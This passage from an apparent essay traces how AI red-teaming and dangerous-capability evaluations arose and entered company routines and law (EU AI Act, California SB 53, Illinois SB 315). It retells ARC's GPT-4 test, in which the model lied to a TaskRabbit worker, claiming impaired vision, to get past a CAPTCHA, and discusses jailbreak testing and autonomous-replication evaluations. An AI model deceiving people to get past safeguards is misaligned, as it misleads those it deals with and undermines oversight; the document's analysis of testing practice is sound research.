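She was open about what the results were for. If companies could agree on a test, they could base if-then promises on it, and none would need to fear that a competitor was ignoring the danger. She wanted to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, persuade some friendly companies to sign up, and then tell policymakers, "okay, now what we want you to do is make this mandatory". She expected officials to accept because it would save them work. In the institutional account, officials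 also adopt procedures that companies already follow, but usually nobody announces the plan in advance.

The dates leave some doubt about whether Barnes and her colleagues intended this from the start. An undated early web page by ARC Evals describes the replication tests as the team's current work and says the team might one day certify companies, but adds, "We aren't sure yet whether we'll establish safety standards." In *34*, an episode of Filan's podcast on AI safety (Filan, 2024), Barnes said she thought that she, Paul Christiano and another colleague had been considering since late 2022 what companies should commit to and how tests fitted in.

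The tests may be slightly older than that. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), the journalist interviewing Barnes understood that she had been working on this sort of set-up since at least the summer of 2022. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025), who had led METR's policy team for about two years, describes the team's task as figuring out what dangerous-capability evaluations should be used for. He says the first version of the if-then request to companies dates from early 2023.

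The fear of catastrophe most likely came first, then the tests, and then, a few months later, the detailed policy. The gap between the tests and the policy may not matter much, because anyone who builds a test to tell whether a model is too dangerous presumably hopes the result will affect what companies do with the model.

### Where the two histories meet

ARC's best-known early test came out of red-teaming. Barnes told Filan that OpenAI had approached her team as part of its general red-teaming programme for GPT-4. OpenAI was recruiting experts to find problems in a forthcoming product, and Barnes's team already had a plan for governing the industry.

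The team improvised the test. They had no good way to connect GPT-4 to the internet, so a person acted as its browser and clicked where the model told them to. They couldn't train the model further, so they sometimes corrected its mistakes by hand to see whether it would otherwise succeed. In one task, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was, and claimed to have impaired vision.

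Barnes later insisted this was a research collaboration, not an audit. Her team had no power to tell OpenAI what to do, and hadn't had the access a proper evaluation needs.

Anthropic's 2023 biosecurity exercise also drew on both traditions. The company and outside specialists first defined the threat, the obstacles that stop people from carrying it out, and the tasks that would show whether a model could remove those obstacles. Experts then tried to break the model, as other red-teamers would. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with the experts over six months and used what it learned to develop repeatable tests. The Forum classifies the exercise as red-teaming, but the exercise's first step is much closer to Barnes's method than to Microsoft's open-ended search.

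Companies also altered Barnes's plan as they took it up. Her team first considered a single standard prescribing safeguards for every company, but the companies differed too much in which safeguards they would find expensive. Google already had strict procedures for protecting Gmail data, for example, while OpenAI had no team for this. A standard that allowed for all these differences would have been full of exceptions, and a simple one would have been stricter than necessary. So the team asked each company to name its own limits, and hoped that general pressure would improve them over time. Callon calls this kind of bargaining enrolment, and as in his study of scallop farming, the people who proposed the plan had to settle for less than they wanted.

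### How well the accounts fit

Red-teaming fits the bottom-up account fairly well. The account fits the hackers best, since they were finding faults long before companies wanted their help, and DEF CON worst, since the White House was involved before the event began. The exercises that developers described in 2022 fall in between. They took place before ChatGPT made language models famous, when most of the customers and politicians who later asked about safety testing were not yet asking. But the 2020 report had already proposed red-teaming as a check on developers' claims, and Microsoft was testing in preparation for a launch.

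The purpose of dangerous-capability tests fits the safety version of the top-down account, but their origin fits it less well. The plan came from ARC, a small group with firm ideas but no authority over companies, so it had to persuade each one in turn to give it access. It is unclear from the surviving documents whether ARC had written down the tests' policy use before it ran the first one.

Dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming also changed in different ways. Autonomous replication featured in some of the early company policies, but Painter writes that he came to worry more about AI systems that automate AI research, because nobody could then say with confidence what the next models would be able to do. The capability tests changed while the aim of preventing a catastrophe stayed the same, as one would expect if the aim came first. Red-teamers have kept writing prompts to make a model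 misbehave, but their reasons have multiplied to include embarrassing replies, election misinformation and public education, which is consistent with several groups having taken up the practice for their own ends.

The corporate account is weakest in explaining how the testing began. Neither the history of red-teaming nor that of dangerous-capability tests starts with a sales department or a company trying to head off a law, and Bing Chat is the closest case. But companies would be unlikely to publish a memo proposing to test models in order to impress regulators, so the absence of one is weak evidence that they had no such motive.

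Much of the other evidence comes from people describing their own work some years later. The description of Microsoft's 2018 team, for instance, comes from a company blog post of August 2023, when red-teaming was already good publicity. The Forum's case studies date from the same year. Barnes was recalling events from about eighteen months earlier when she spoke to Filan. Her team had done its evaluations under confidentiality agreements, so it needed the companies' permission to publish anything about that work.

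Most of what companies did internally before 2022 has never become public. If it was mainly engineers trying to break their own models and fixing what they found, the bottom-up account is stronger than it looks. A few documents would help a good deal in judging this, such as the proposal for Microsoft's team, OpenAI's instructions to the people who attacked DALL·E 2, and its first message inviting ARC to test GPT-4.

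## What changes when companies make testing a department and a selling point

When Microsoft's specialists first probed GPT-4, they had no fixed list of risks and could follow up on anything that looked odd. A company that constantly releases new versions can't easily test everything this way. It needs dedicated testers, a deadline, and results that other teams can read. Is the testing still a search for faults under these arrangements?

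Companies rarely let researchers watch staff at work, so most of the evidence comes from asking them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of "responsible AI" work, a term that covers fairness, privacy, explainability and safety. Of these studies, 106 used interviews and only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people at work and questions them as they go. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that develops and sells AI. The review covers fairness testing and documentation much more than red-teaming, so it is mainly a guide to what happens when a company takes up any test that its product teams didn't ask for.

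### From a personal favour to a release step

Fairness testing checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. In the studies from 2019 to 2022, many practitioners had never done it. Those who had were often acting on their own initiative or reacting to a public embarrassment, and some informal checks began with "water cooler conversations". From 2023, more interviewees described in-house procedures and dedicated jobs for this testing. Some companies counted good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

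Different researchers interviewed different people in those years, so part of this trend could come from who agreed to talk. Vaast's 2025 study, one of the 161, avoids this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought the field was taking AI ethics more seriously than before. But this is evidence about attitudes, and a company can take a subject more seriously without improving how it tests for it.

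Ahlawat and colleagues show how a test spreads from one enthusiast to a whole company. Between February and July 2023, when many AI ethics teams were new, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, five selling to businesses and three running social media. One interviewee's team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so it had to look around the company for people to work with. Those who agreed often had a personal interest in fairness and some time to spare.

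From there, a successful test usually went through the same steps. The ethics team built a measurement for one product, checked that the product's engineers learned something useful from it, packaged it so that others could run it without help, and finally got it built into software that everybody used. At some companies this was the A/B testing platform, which compares two versions of a product by giving them to different users. An engineer comparing how often people clicked on each version would now see a fairness figure as well. Release reviews developed similarly. At first they were optional, and staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get anyone to take part. Later, with support from senior management, some companies made them compulsory.

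This is quite close to what Callon described at St Brieuc Bay. The testers wanted something, restated it in terms of what other people wanted, and gave up part of it in the bargaining. These stories give some support to the bottom-up account, because in them junior staff persuaded the company to have a test, rather than the company seeking one to serve its interests.

Product teams listened only if the law required a change or soon might, if the change would make the product better for most users, or if a scandal was already under way. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could overrule any number of unhappy executives. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there was no near-term legal risk and fixing the problem would hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road".

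Staff learned to choose their projects accordingly. One engineer wanted to help people find better local civic content, but the team that owned the product was reluctant because so few users would notice. Another interviewee had worked on explaining to users how the company's systems reached their decisions, until the team's goal became legal compliance. So the tests that survive aren't necessarily the ones that find the worst faults. Under the institutional account, companies would keep the tests that outsiders can easily confirm. In these interviews, the selection happens earlier, when a tester has to justify the work to a product manager, who may never have thought about what an auditor would want.

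Under the older arrangement, when fairness testing depended on finding a sympathetic colleague, a product whose engineers weren't interested got no test, however much harm it did. A standard measurement on a shared platform covers that product too. At companies with established reviews, some senior managers also read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had picked its data to look good.

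The routine gave ethics staff little power over products. Ahlawat and colleagues found that these staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over getting it fixed, and even the measuring depended on product teams. One product team wouldn't give the testers a connection to the system that matched what customers would use, so the testers had to write programs that collected the product's answers from the outside to examine it properly.

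The review by Deng and colleagues suggests that this wasn't limited to eight companies or to 2023. More than 120 of its 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than the rest of AI development. In several studies, practitioners worried that lack of time and money was turning their own procedures into "check-the-box" exercises. In finance, healthcare and personnel work, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but didn't assign it to anyone with the right expertise. That is close to symbolic compliance, although an interviewer would have trouble distinguishing it from a company's inability to find or afford such an expert.

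Lack of expertise can spoil a test even if everybody means well. In one of the reviewed studies, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, and then cited the ones they had picked as proof that the model was fair. Suppose an unfair model has a 20% chance of passing any one metric, and an engineer runs ten. If the metrics were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be

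1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%.

Real fairness metrics overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still above 20%. People can also make this mistake faster with a toolkit that speeds up testing.

### Where the red team sits

The closest look at red-teaming inside companies comes from China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people, including technology company staff, contractors and university researchers. The main interviews lasted 46 minutes on average. The sample is small, more than half of the interviewees had been red-teaming for less than a year, and the researchers found some of them through other interviewees. But only nine of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had any participants in Asia, so the study covers people whom most of this research leaves out.

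Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that started only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before the public release. At that stage, a fault in one answer may need only a filter, but a fault in the basic design could mean months of rebuilding. A contractor recalled that on the fifth day of one exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the people defending the system, the "blue team", win to save a lot of trouble later. The contractor also described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

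Ren and colleagues call this *organisational resistance*. They use *inertia* for a less obvious problem, in which nobody stops the testers but the testers look in the wrong places. Red-teamers who work alongside a model's developers know how it was trained, and tend to look for faults where the developers have already thought to look. One outside expert's manager told testers to use their imaginations and skip any attack already described online, because the engineers would have fixed it.

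Somebody has to check that old faults are gone. The invented tester did this when she reran her 400 prompts about forged prescriptions and found that two still worked. The manager's advice sounds sensible for a bug hunt, because engineers learn more from a new attack than from an old one, but a red team that gets credit only for new attacks won't find those two prompts.

The third pattern is *mediocracy*, Ren and colleagues' word for settling for the minimum. The expert with the imaginative manager was testing a government chatbot. He received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. On a social media platform, a team of four oversaw a program that wrote comments under users' posts. They divided up a list of keywords and talked about nothing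 else. An engineer at an online shopping company said it aimed to be "the second least" compliant in the industry on AI safety, because safer products annoy customers, and regulators go after only the worst offender.

If regulators did punish only the worst company, this plan would work for any one firm but serve the public badly. Each company would only need to be slightly better than the one below it, so the whole industry could get worse without the ranking changing. A fixed minimum standard would limit how far companies could decline, though it would give them no reason to exceed it.

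The interviews covered each organisation at only one moment, so they don't show whether a once lively practice had declined. The keyword lists came from the authorities, so in those cases red-teaming may have been a compliance exercise from the start. Chinese content rules also differ from any that American developers have to follow. But the late timing and the pressure from bosses are easier to imagine elsewhere, and Ahlawat and colleagues heard similar things in the United States. One of their interviewees joined the work on a major product three months before launch, and heard that it didn't matter what the team found.

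Company size probably matters too. Eleven of the red-teamers Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on them, because the existing ones were inaccurate or didn't suit their needs. OpenAI, by contrast, spent heavily on automated jailbreak testing for Astra. The shopping company's engineer said that firms trying to catch up use their scarce computing power to win users. Deng and colleagues report that start-ups find it harder than large companies to support responsible-AI work. A developer with a large safety department could therefore avoid some of these problems, or it could have better tools and still face the same problems.

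### Who does the unpleasant part

Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with content moderation on social media. In both jobs, people read or watch harmful material for hours and categorize it. One expert whom Ren and colleagues interviewed made the same comparison unprompted, describing red-teaming as moderation done in advance.

Working conditions are also similar. Most of the companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological support, and one red-teamer said that staff had to look after their own mental health. At the shopping company, a mostly male team once tested for AI-generated pornography, but men who found the work distressing moved to other tasks or resigned. Managers thought women were less likely to quit, and eventually women did all of the work. Another organisation's red team consisted of four part-time interns. But a company building a therapy chatbot offered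 its distressed test users a conversation in person, followed by help from a counsellor.

These conditions affect the quality of the tests as well as the welfare of the testers. An intern is poorly placed to tell a product director to delay a launch. If most of a team has been there for less than a year, hardly anyone will notice that this year's test is easier than the last one. Even after a decade of having a red-teaming department, a company could have very little record of what the department used to find.

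### How probing turns into a score

When a tester finds a new way to fool a chatbot, she learns something, but her manager can't compare it with last month's discovery. To compare two models, or two attacks on the same model, testers need a fixed set of prompts and a common measure. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people about such prompt sets. The lead author works at IBM Research, and one of her co-authors did the research as an intern there. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students, and three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to talk. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about how companies organise testing, but they show what happens to prompts as people pass them on.

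Some of the 22 started red-teaming out of curiosity. One had seen Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another had read a forum where people discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. Twenty of the 22 saw red-teaming as exploration, a search through more possible prompts than anyone could try.

Yet ten of the 22 interviewees worked with prompts that somebody else had collected, often for a good reason. One chose a data set that earlier papers had used, to make the comparison with those papers fair. But each data set reflected a particular idea of harm, which people who reused it seldom questioned. They also made their own choices about what to include. One interviewee took mostly requests for illegal advice because he considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another had built a collection of prompts about social stigmas and kept only those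 that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. Any "stigma" score later produced with that collection depends partly on this decision.

Repetition can distort a score too. One interviewee found that BeaverTails, a widely used collection, listed more than a hundred harmful actions, many of them the same action in different words. In a hypothetical set of 500 prompts, 300 reword a single request that the model has learned to refuse. The other 200 are all different, and the model helps with 20 of them. The attack success rate is 20 out of 500, or 4%. If each distinct request counts once, the rate is 20 out of 201, or about 10%.

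An AI model or a simpler classifier then judges most of the answers, because there can be far too many for people to read. One interviewee's red-teaming competition produced more than two million chats. One interviewee found that these automated judges could give the same prompt different scores on different occasions. Some answers are also hard for anybody to classify, such as a refusal followed by the forbidden information, or instructions for a bomb that would never explode.

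When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can matter more than the model's. If p is the true failure rate, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the model that helps with forged prescriptions has a true failure rate of 0.5%, and the company's internal limit is 1%. If the judge misses 10% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate would be 1.4%. It would be 0.25% with a judge that misses half of the harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. The company could therefore pass or fail its own test by changing the judge, and people who read the compliance file would have no way to tell.

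The need for comparison also favours short tests. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked with single messages, which are easy to store and run again. Conversations are harder to repeat, because each reply changes what the tester would say next, but they may carry more of the danger. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite work by Singhania and colleagues in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after five turns of conversation in English.

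Turning exploratory testing into a reusable score makes it better at showing whether one version is safer than another on known problems, but worse at finding problems nobody has thought of. The corporate account explained the many percentages in safety documents by how easy they are to advertise. That part of the account is weakened by the fact that PhD students with nothing to sell also report percentages, because they need to compare their results with other people's. Marketing departments may welcome such figures, but they didn't have to request them.

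### When the tests have customers

In the Chinese study, one contractor's red team was testing weather-prediction software and got it to produce reports of disasters that never happened, with some entertaining touches. The leadership liked the reports and thought they could use them on social media to attract people to the product. Then the testers got into the underlying system and found that they could pause the weather sensors linked to it. The defenders couldn't fix the flaw, which was in the basic design. The leadership was furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

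This is only one man's story, but in it an amusing failure could help sell the product, while one that would be expensive to fix could only hinder sales.

Leicht has argued that alarming results from capability tests can also work as advertising. When OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a widely used browser, an official could read this as a warning, while a security company might see a reason to buy access, since a model that can break into software can also help find the flaws that need fixing. Most safety tests don't work as advertising, because a result such as a chatbot helping people forge prescriptions doesn't make customers more likely to buy it. If Leicht is right, we should expect companies to be more willing to publish evidence that a model is dangerously capable than evidence that it is badly controlled.

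His argument explains why a company might not mind publishing such a result, but it explains less well why anyone ran the test. Barnes's team began its replication tests when models were too weak for the results to impress a customer. The same tests could become good publicity a few years later simply because the models had improved.

Some of the people whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed inside companies presented ethics work as quality control, arguing that customers won't stay with a product that insults them or makes things up. This argument led companies to adopt tests, but it also limited them. During work on a new generative AI product, one ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team refused because it saw the ability to respond to such requests as an exciting feature to sell. It eventually accepted stricter rules in other parts of the system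 and kept the feature. In another case, a company introduced a list of blocked terms before publicly demonstrating its forthcoming products, and the list broke other systems in the company.

Deng and colleagues also report studies by Metcalf and colleagues (2019) and by Mittal and colleagues (2024) in which organisations adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. For that purpose, having a tool with a good name matters much more than whether the tool finds anything.

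Other companies sell the testing itself, like the private red-teaming organisations that OpenAI used for Astra. Two people in the Chinese study worked for such firms, and they described their work mostly in the language of computer security, as playing the hacker and finding technical flaws. Staff at technology companies talked more about judging how a system and its users respond. Two people can't represent a whole trade, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. A client can write "find a way into the server" into a contract and check whether the contractor has done it, while it is much harder to price the job of finding out whether a chatbot is bad for lonely teenagers.

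### Can buyers make the tests better?

But commercial motives can help safety testing. Proper testing is expensive, and the most common complaint in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed is that nobody will pay for it. If safety helps to sell a product, the testers get a budget. Buyers can also ask for evidence, which a company's own junior staff can hardly do. In two studies in the review, by Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and by Schor and colleagues (2024), work on making models' decisions explainable got more organisational support once customers visibly wanted it.

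The Chinese interviews contain a small example of outside pressure. An engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up said that the first results fell short of Apple's requirements for its App Store, which put the company under a lot of pressure. The company had a running joke that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, but the red team's results mattered because the company had to meet Apple's standard before it could sell anything.

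The commercial reward for better testing depends on whether buyers can tell good testing from bad. In a hypothetical case, two chatbots each have ten serious faults. The maker of the first pays a contractor $100,000 for a thorough test that finds eight of them. The maker of the second pays $30,000 for a quick test that finds two. Both fix the faults found and can truthfully say, "Independently red-teamed. All identified issues resolved." The first chatbot still has two serious faults, and the second has eight. A hospital that sees only this statement has no reason to pay more for the first chatbot, so its maker has spent an extra $70,000 without gaining any sales.

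The hospital could write 50 prompts of its own and keep them secret until the day of the trial. If each remaining fault shows up in 1% of the answers, and no two show up in the same answer, the hospital should expect one bad answer from the first chatbot and four from the second. The test is crude, and chance could easily hide the difference. But unlike the sentence in the brochure, it gives the makers a reason to prefer the thorough contractor.

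But buyers have little reason to look for harm to strangers, as Burnat and Davidson showed with their model. So customers will probably improve the tests for everyday failures, such as wrong or offensive answers, but do little for the tests of dangerous capabilities, which most worry the people who planned the tests.

### What the people inside can say about motive

Employees are good witnesses to what happened around them, such as when they were brought into a project, which arguments got a hearing, and which colleagues lost their jobs. The engineer who spoke of being "the second least" compliant deserves particular attention, because people don't usually invent things that embarrass themselves and their employer. But the engineer was describing company policy set by people far more senior.

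None of the interview studies puts the question to those people. Ahlawat and colleagues decided not to recruit from legal and policy departments, and their account of disputes between ethics staff and product teams comes from the ethics side. Many of their interviewees admitted they had little insight into how product teams made final decisions. People whose advice the company ignored may also be more eager to talk to researchers than people whose advice it took. But researchers probably never hear about some of the worst experiences, because the people who had them signed confidentiality agreements or want to keep their jobs.

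Several interviewees deliberately avoided arguments about right and wrong by describing what they wanted in product terms. Someone who cared about racial bias, for example, would write a proposal about user engagement. A historian who later found that proposal in the company's files would conclude that the test had a commercial origin, and only an interview with the person who wrote it could correct the mistake. A new employee who inherits the test will probably have only the proposal to go on, and it contains no other reason to keep the test running if engagement stops improving.

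## How company testing routines entered law

Legislators know company testing mostly from the companies' documents, and since 2023 they have been writing rules based on them. The dates show that companies were already using much of what went into those rules.

| Element | First documented company use | Voluntary pledge | Binding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Microsoft's AI red team, 2018; exercises with language models, 2022 | White House commitments, July 2023 | US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025); Article 55 of the EU AI Act, from August 2025 |
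| Capability thresholds | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | California's SB 53, from January 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Outside experts and ARC on GPT-4, from August 2022 | White House commitments, July 2023 | EU Code of Practice, July 2025 (for companies that sign); Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 |
| Published safety frameworks | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, from January 2026; New York's RAISE Act and SB 315, from January 2027 |

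Each element was already in use at one or more companies before any government required it. None of these laws demanded a kind of test nobody had run. If one had, it would have counted against the bottom-up account. But some ideas came from outside the companies. Barnes's group was asking developers for if-then promises in early 2023, months before Anthropic published the first policy built on them.

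AI companies' pledges on safety testing were partly proposals for legislation. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would have their models red-teamed by both insiders and outsiders and publish reports on what the models could do. They meant to keep these promises until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. American states later made the frameworks compulsory but didn't require developers to include that last promise in them.

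### Testing by order and by code

President Biden's October 2023 *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This definition, like the Frontier Model Forum's from the same year, covers almost any test. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough measure of the computing used, had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and what red-teaming had found. NIST, the federal standards agency, was to write guidelines for the tests, and until it did, companies reported on whatever tests they had run. The order adopted the companies' own testing routine but didn't require a model to pass any test.

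President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Companies kept red-teaming, which suggests they had reasons beyond satisfying the US government. These may have included the European duties due to start that August. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a government review of powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) calls this a full circle, but the new review is voluntary. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the final text provides for a month of access to a model before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

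Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes documented adversarial testing. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. "State of the art" is about as vague as "adequate" notice in privacy law. Most state-of-the-art AI testing happens inside the companies, so officials have to ask them what the phrase means.

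Independent experts finished a more detailed Code of Practice in July 2025 after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Companies can choose to follow it to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories write a safety framework and set their own risk tiers, as leading companies already did. But they must also report to the EU's AI Office and examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation. They must hold back a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. They must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Politico reported in February 2025 that Google thought the EU's rules for advanced AI were a step in the wrong direction. Google still signed the final Code, while Meta refused.

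Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's law.

### California's template

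California's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required annual outside audits. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, who produced a report. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that the next bill adopted key elements of that report.

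That bill was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires two documents modeled on ones that AI companies had already been writing. Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a safety framework that describes their capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside evaluators. With each new model, they must also publish a report that is effectively a system card.

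The act also creates duties that companies hadn't taken on voluntarily. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must not make false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who report it.

The developer still chooses the thresholds and the tests, and decides whether outsiders take part. It has to follow its framework, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a company has promised to pause when a model reaches a certain level of skill in biology, and a model then reaches it. The company can publish a new framework without the promise and carry on, but the act forbids it from carrying on while the promise is still in its published framework.

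According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic kept its voluntary policy entirely outside SB 53 by publishing a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, just before the law took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher, who draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks company policies, thinks Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. A company lawyer might reply that anything beyond the legal minimum only gives the state more grounds for a fine, but following that advice would produce the same thin document whatever the company's motives.

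The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three groups as the bill's source: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The last two campaign for AI safety. So the legislation that made company frameworks compulsory came, at least formally, from advocates rather than industry. The final act omits a requirement they may have wanted, included in a July 2025 version, for annual outside audits from 2030.

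In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with the federal government's testing centre. This would have made a voluntary arrangement a legal defence, much as employers' grievance procedures became one in American civil rights law. The final act contains a much narrower version, which lets the state accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own.

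### How the template spread

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned deploying any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's text and no longer contains the ban. It also lowers the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days.

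In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law. Its SB 315 "closely tracks" the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and Illinois Senate Republicans also describe it as modelled on them (*New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). A similar bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. It then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the Senate's leader that it considered the bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

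All these texts share details that nobody has a strong reason to prefer. Utah's bill used thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, as California's act does. A compute limit half as high would have been equally defensible, and the EU presumes that a model is risky from 10²⁵ operations. Legislators were copying one another, and the 10²⁶ figure goes back to Biden's revoked executive order, not to a company's safety policy.

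SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition didn't come from the companies' researchers either. Shevlane and colleagues had written about tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Legislators adopted the planners' procedure but applied it to much smaller disasters. They set no limit on how likely a disaster may be, so the lower threshold mostly widens what developers have to assess and report.

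### Audits of a promise

Illinois's main addition is the annual audit. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this the first such requirement in any state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves.

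But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. Suppose the invented tester again measures a failure rate of 0.5%, with an upper limit of 1.8%, but her prompts now ask for help with a weapon, since forged prescriptions are too minor for any of these laws. If the company has committed in its framework to a measured rate below 1%, it passes the audit. If it has committed to an upper limit below 1%, it fails with the same model and the same test results. A company that has committed only to "assess and address material risks" can hardly fail, so vaguer commitments make an audit easier to pass.

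Industry views on audits vary. The law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary described the Illinois requirement as contentious among some industry groups. But Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that large AI developers and safety advocates both already supported third-party auditing. A large developer that pays for outside evaluation voluntarily loses little when its competitors have to pay too, and an audit against its own framework poses little threat to it.

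Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow conflict-of-interest rules. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and a certificate would help the developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm the model caused. SB 813 resembles the last stage of legal endogeneity more closely than any of the laws above, but it would have written the defence into law from the start instead of leaving it to judges.

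### What the rules require a report to say

Even when a rule requires tests, readers may still be unable to judge them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 25 earlier papers to list nine things a reader needs to know. Three are general: the reasons for the method, its assumptions and its limits. The others are who did the testing, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, whether anything threatened the integrity of the process (such as who chose and paid the testers), and whether anyone reviewed the work.

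They then checked whether each of 21 governance documents, including regulations, international declarations and company policies, required or recommended reporting these items. Only 8 covered the integrity of the process, and only 2 covered access and resources. The EU's rules, which they scored using the third draft of the Code, covered all nine items, while Biden's order covered two.

The worst omission is probably testers' access to the model. One outside team might have two days with a model whose safety filters are switched on, while another has six weeks with a version that has no filters. Both could truthfully report that they "found no significant help with biological weapons", and under nearly all of the 21 documents neither would have to disclose how long it had or whether the filters were on.

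The six company policies covered 6.5 of the nine items on average, while the five national texts from outside the EU, which included a Brazilian bill and optional guidance from Singapore, covered fewer than one. This gap is limited evidence that companies know more about testing than legislators do, because the two averages don't measure quite the same thing. Staufer and colleagues gave company policies a point for disclosing an item and laws a point for requiring or recommending disclosure. Laws also tend to leave such details to later guidance.

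The reports that companies and evaluators published were no better on these points. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 of them from 0 to 2 on each item. The average was 1.25 for describing what was tested, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. None stated when its results would go out of date, for instance after further training of the model. The experts interviewed for the study said that other evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers lack the time and technical background to read them closely.

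The American state laws came too late for the survey to cover. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, and the Illinois act goes further on audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises it as setting requirements for auditors' access and for the publication of results. But those rules apply to the audit of the framework, so a developer can meet them without publishing anything more about its tests of the model.

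### One institute, two official purposes

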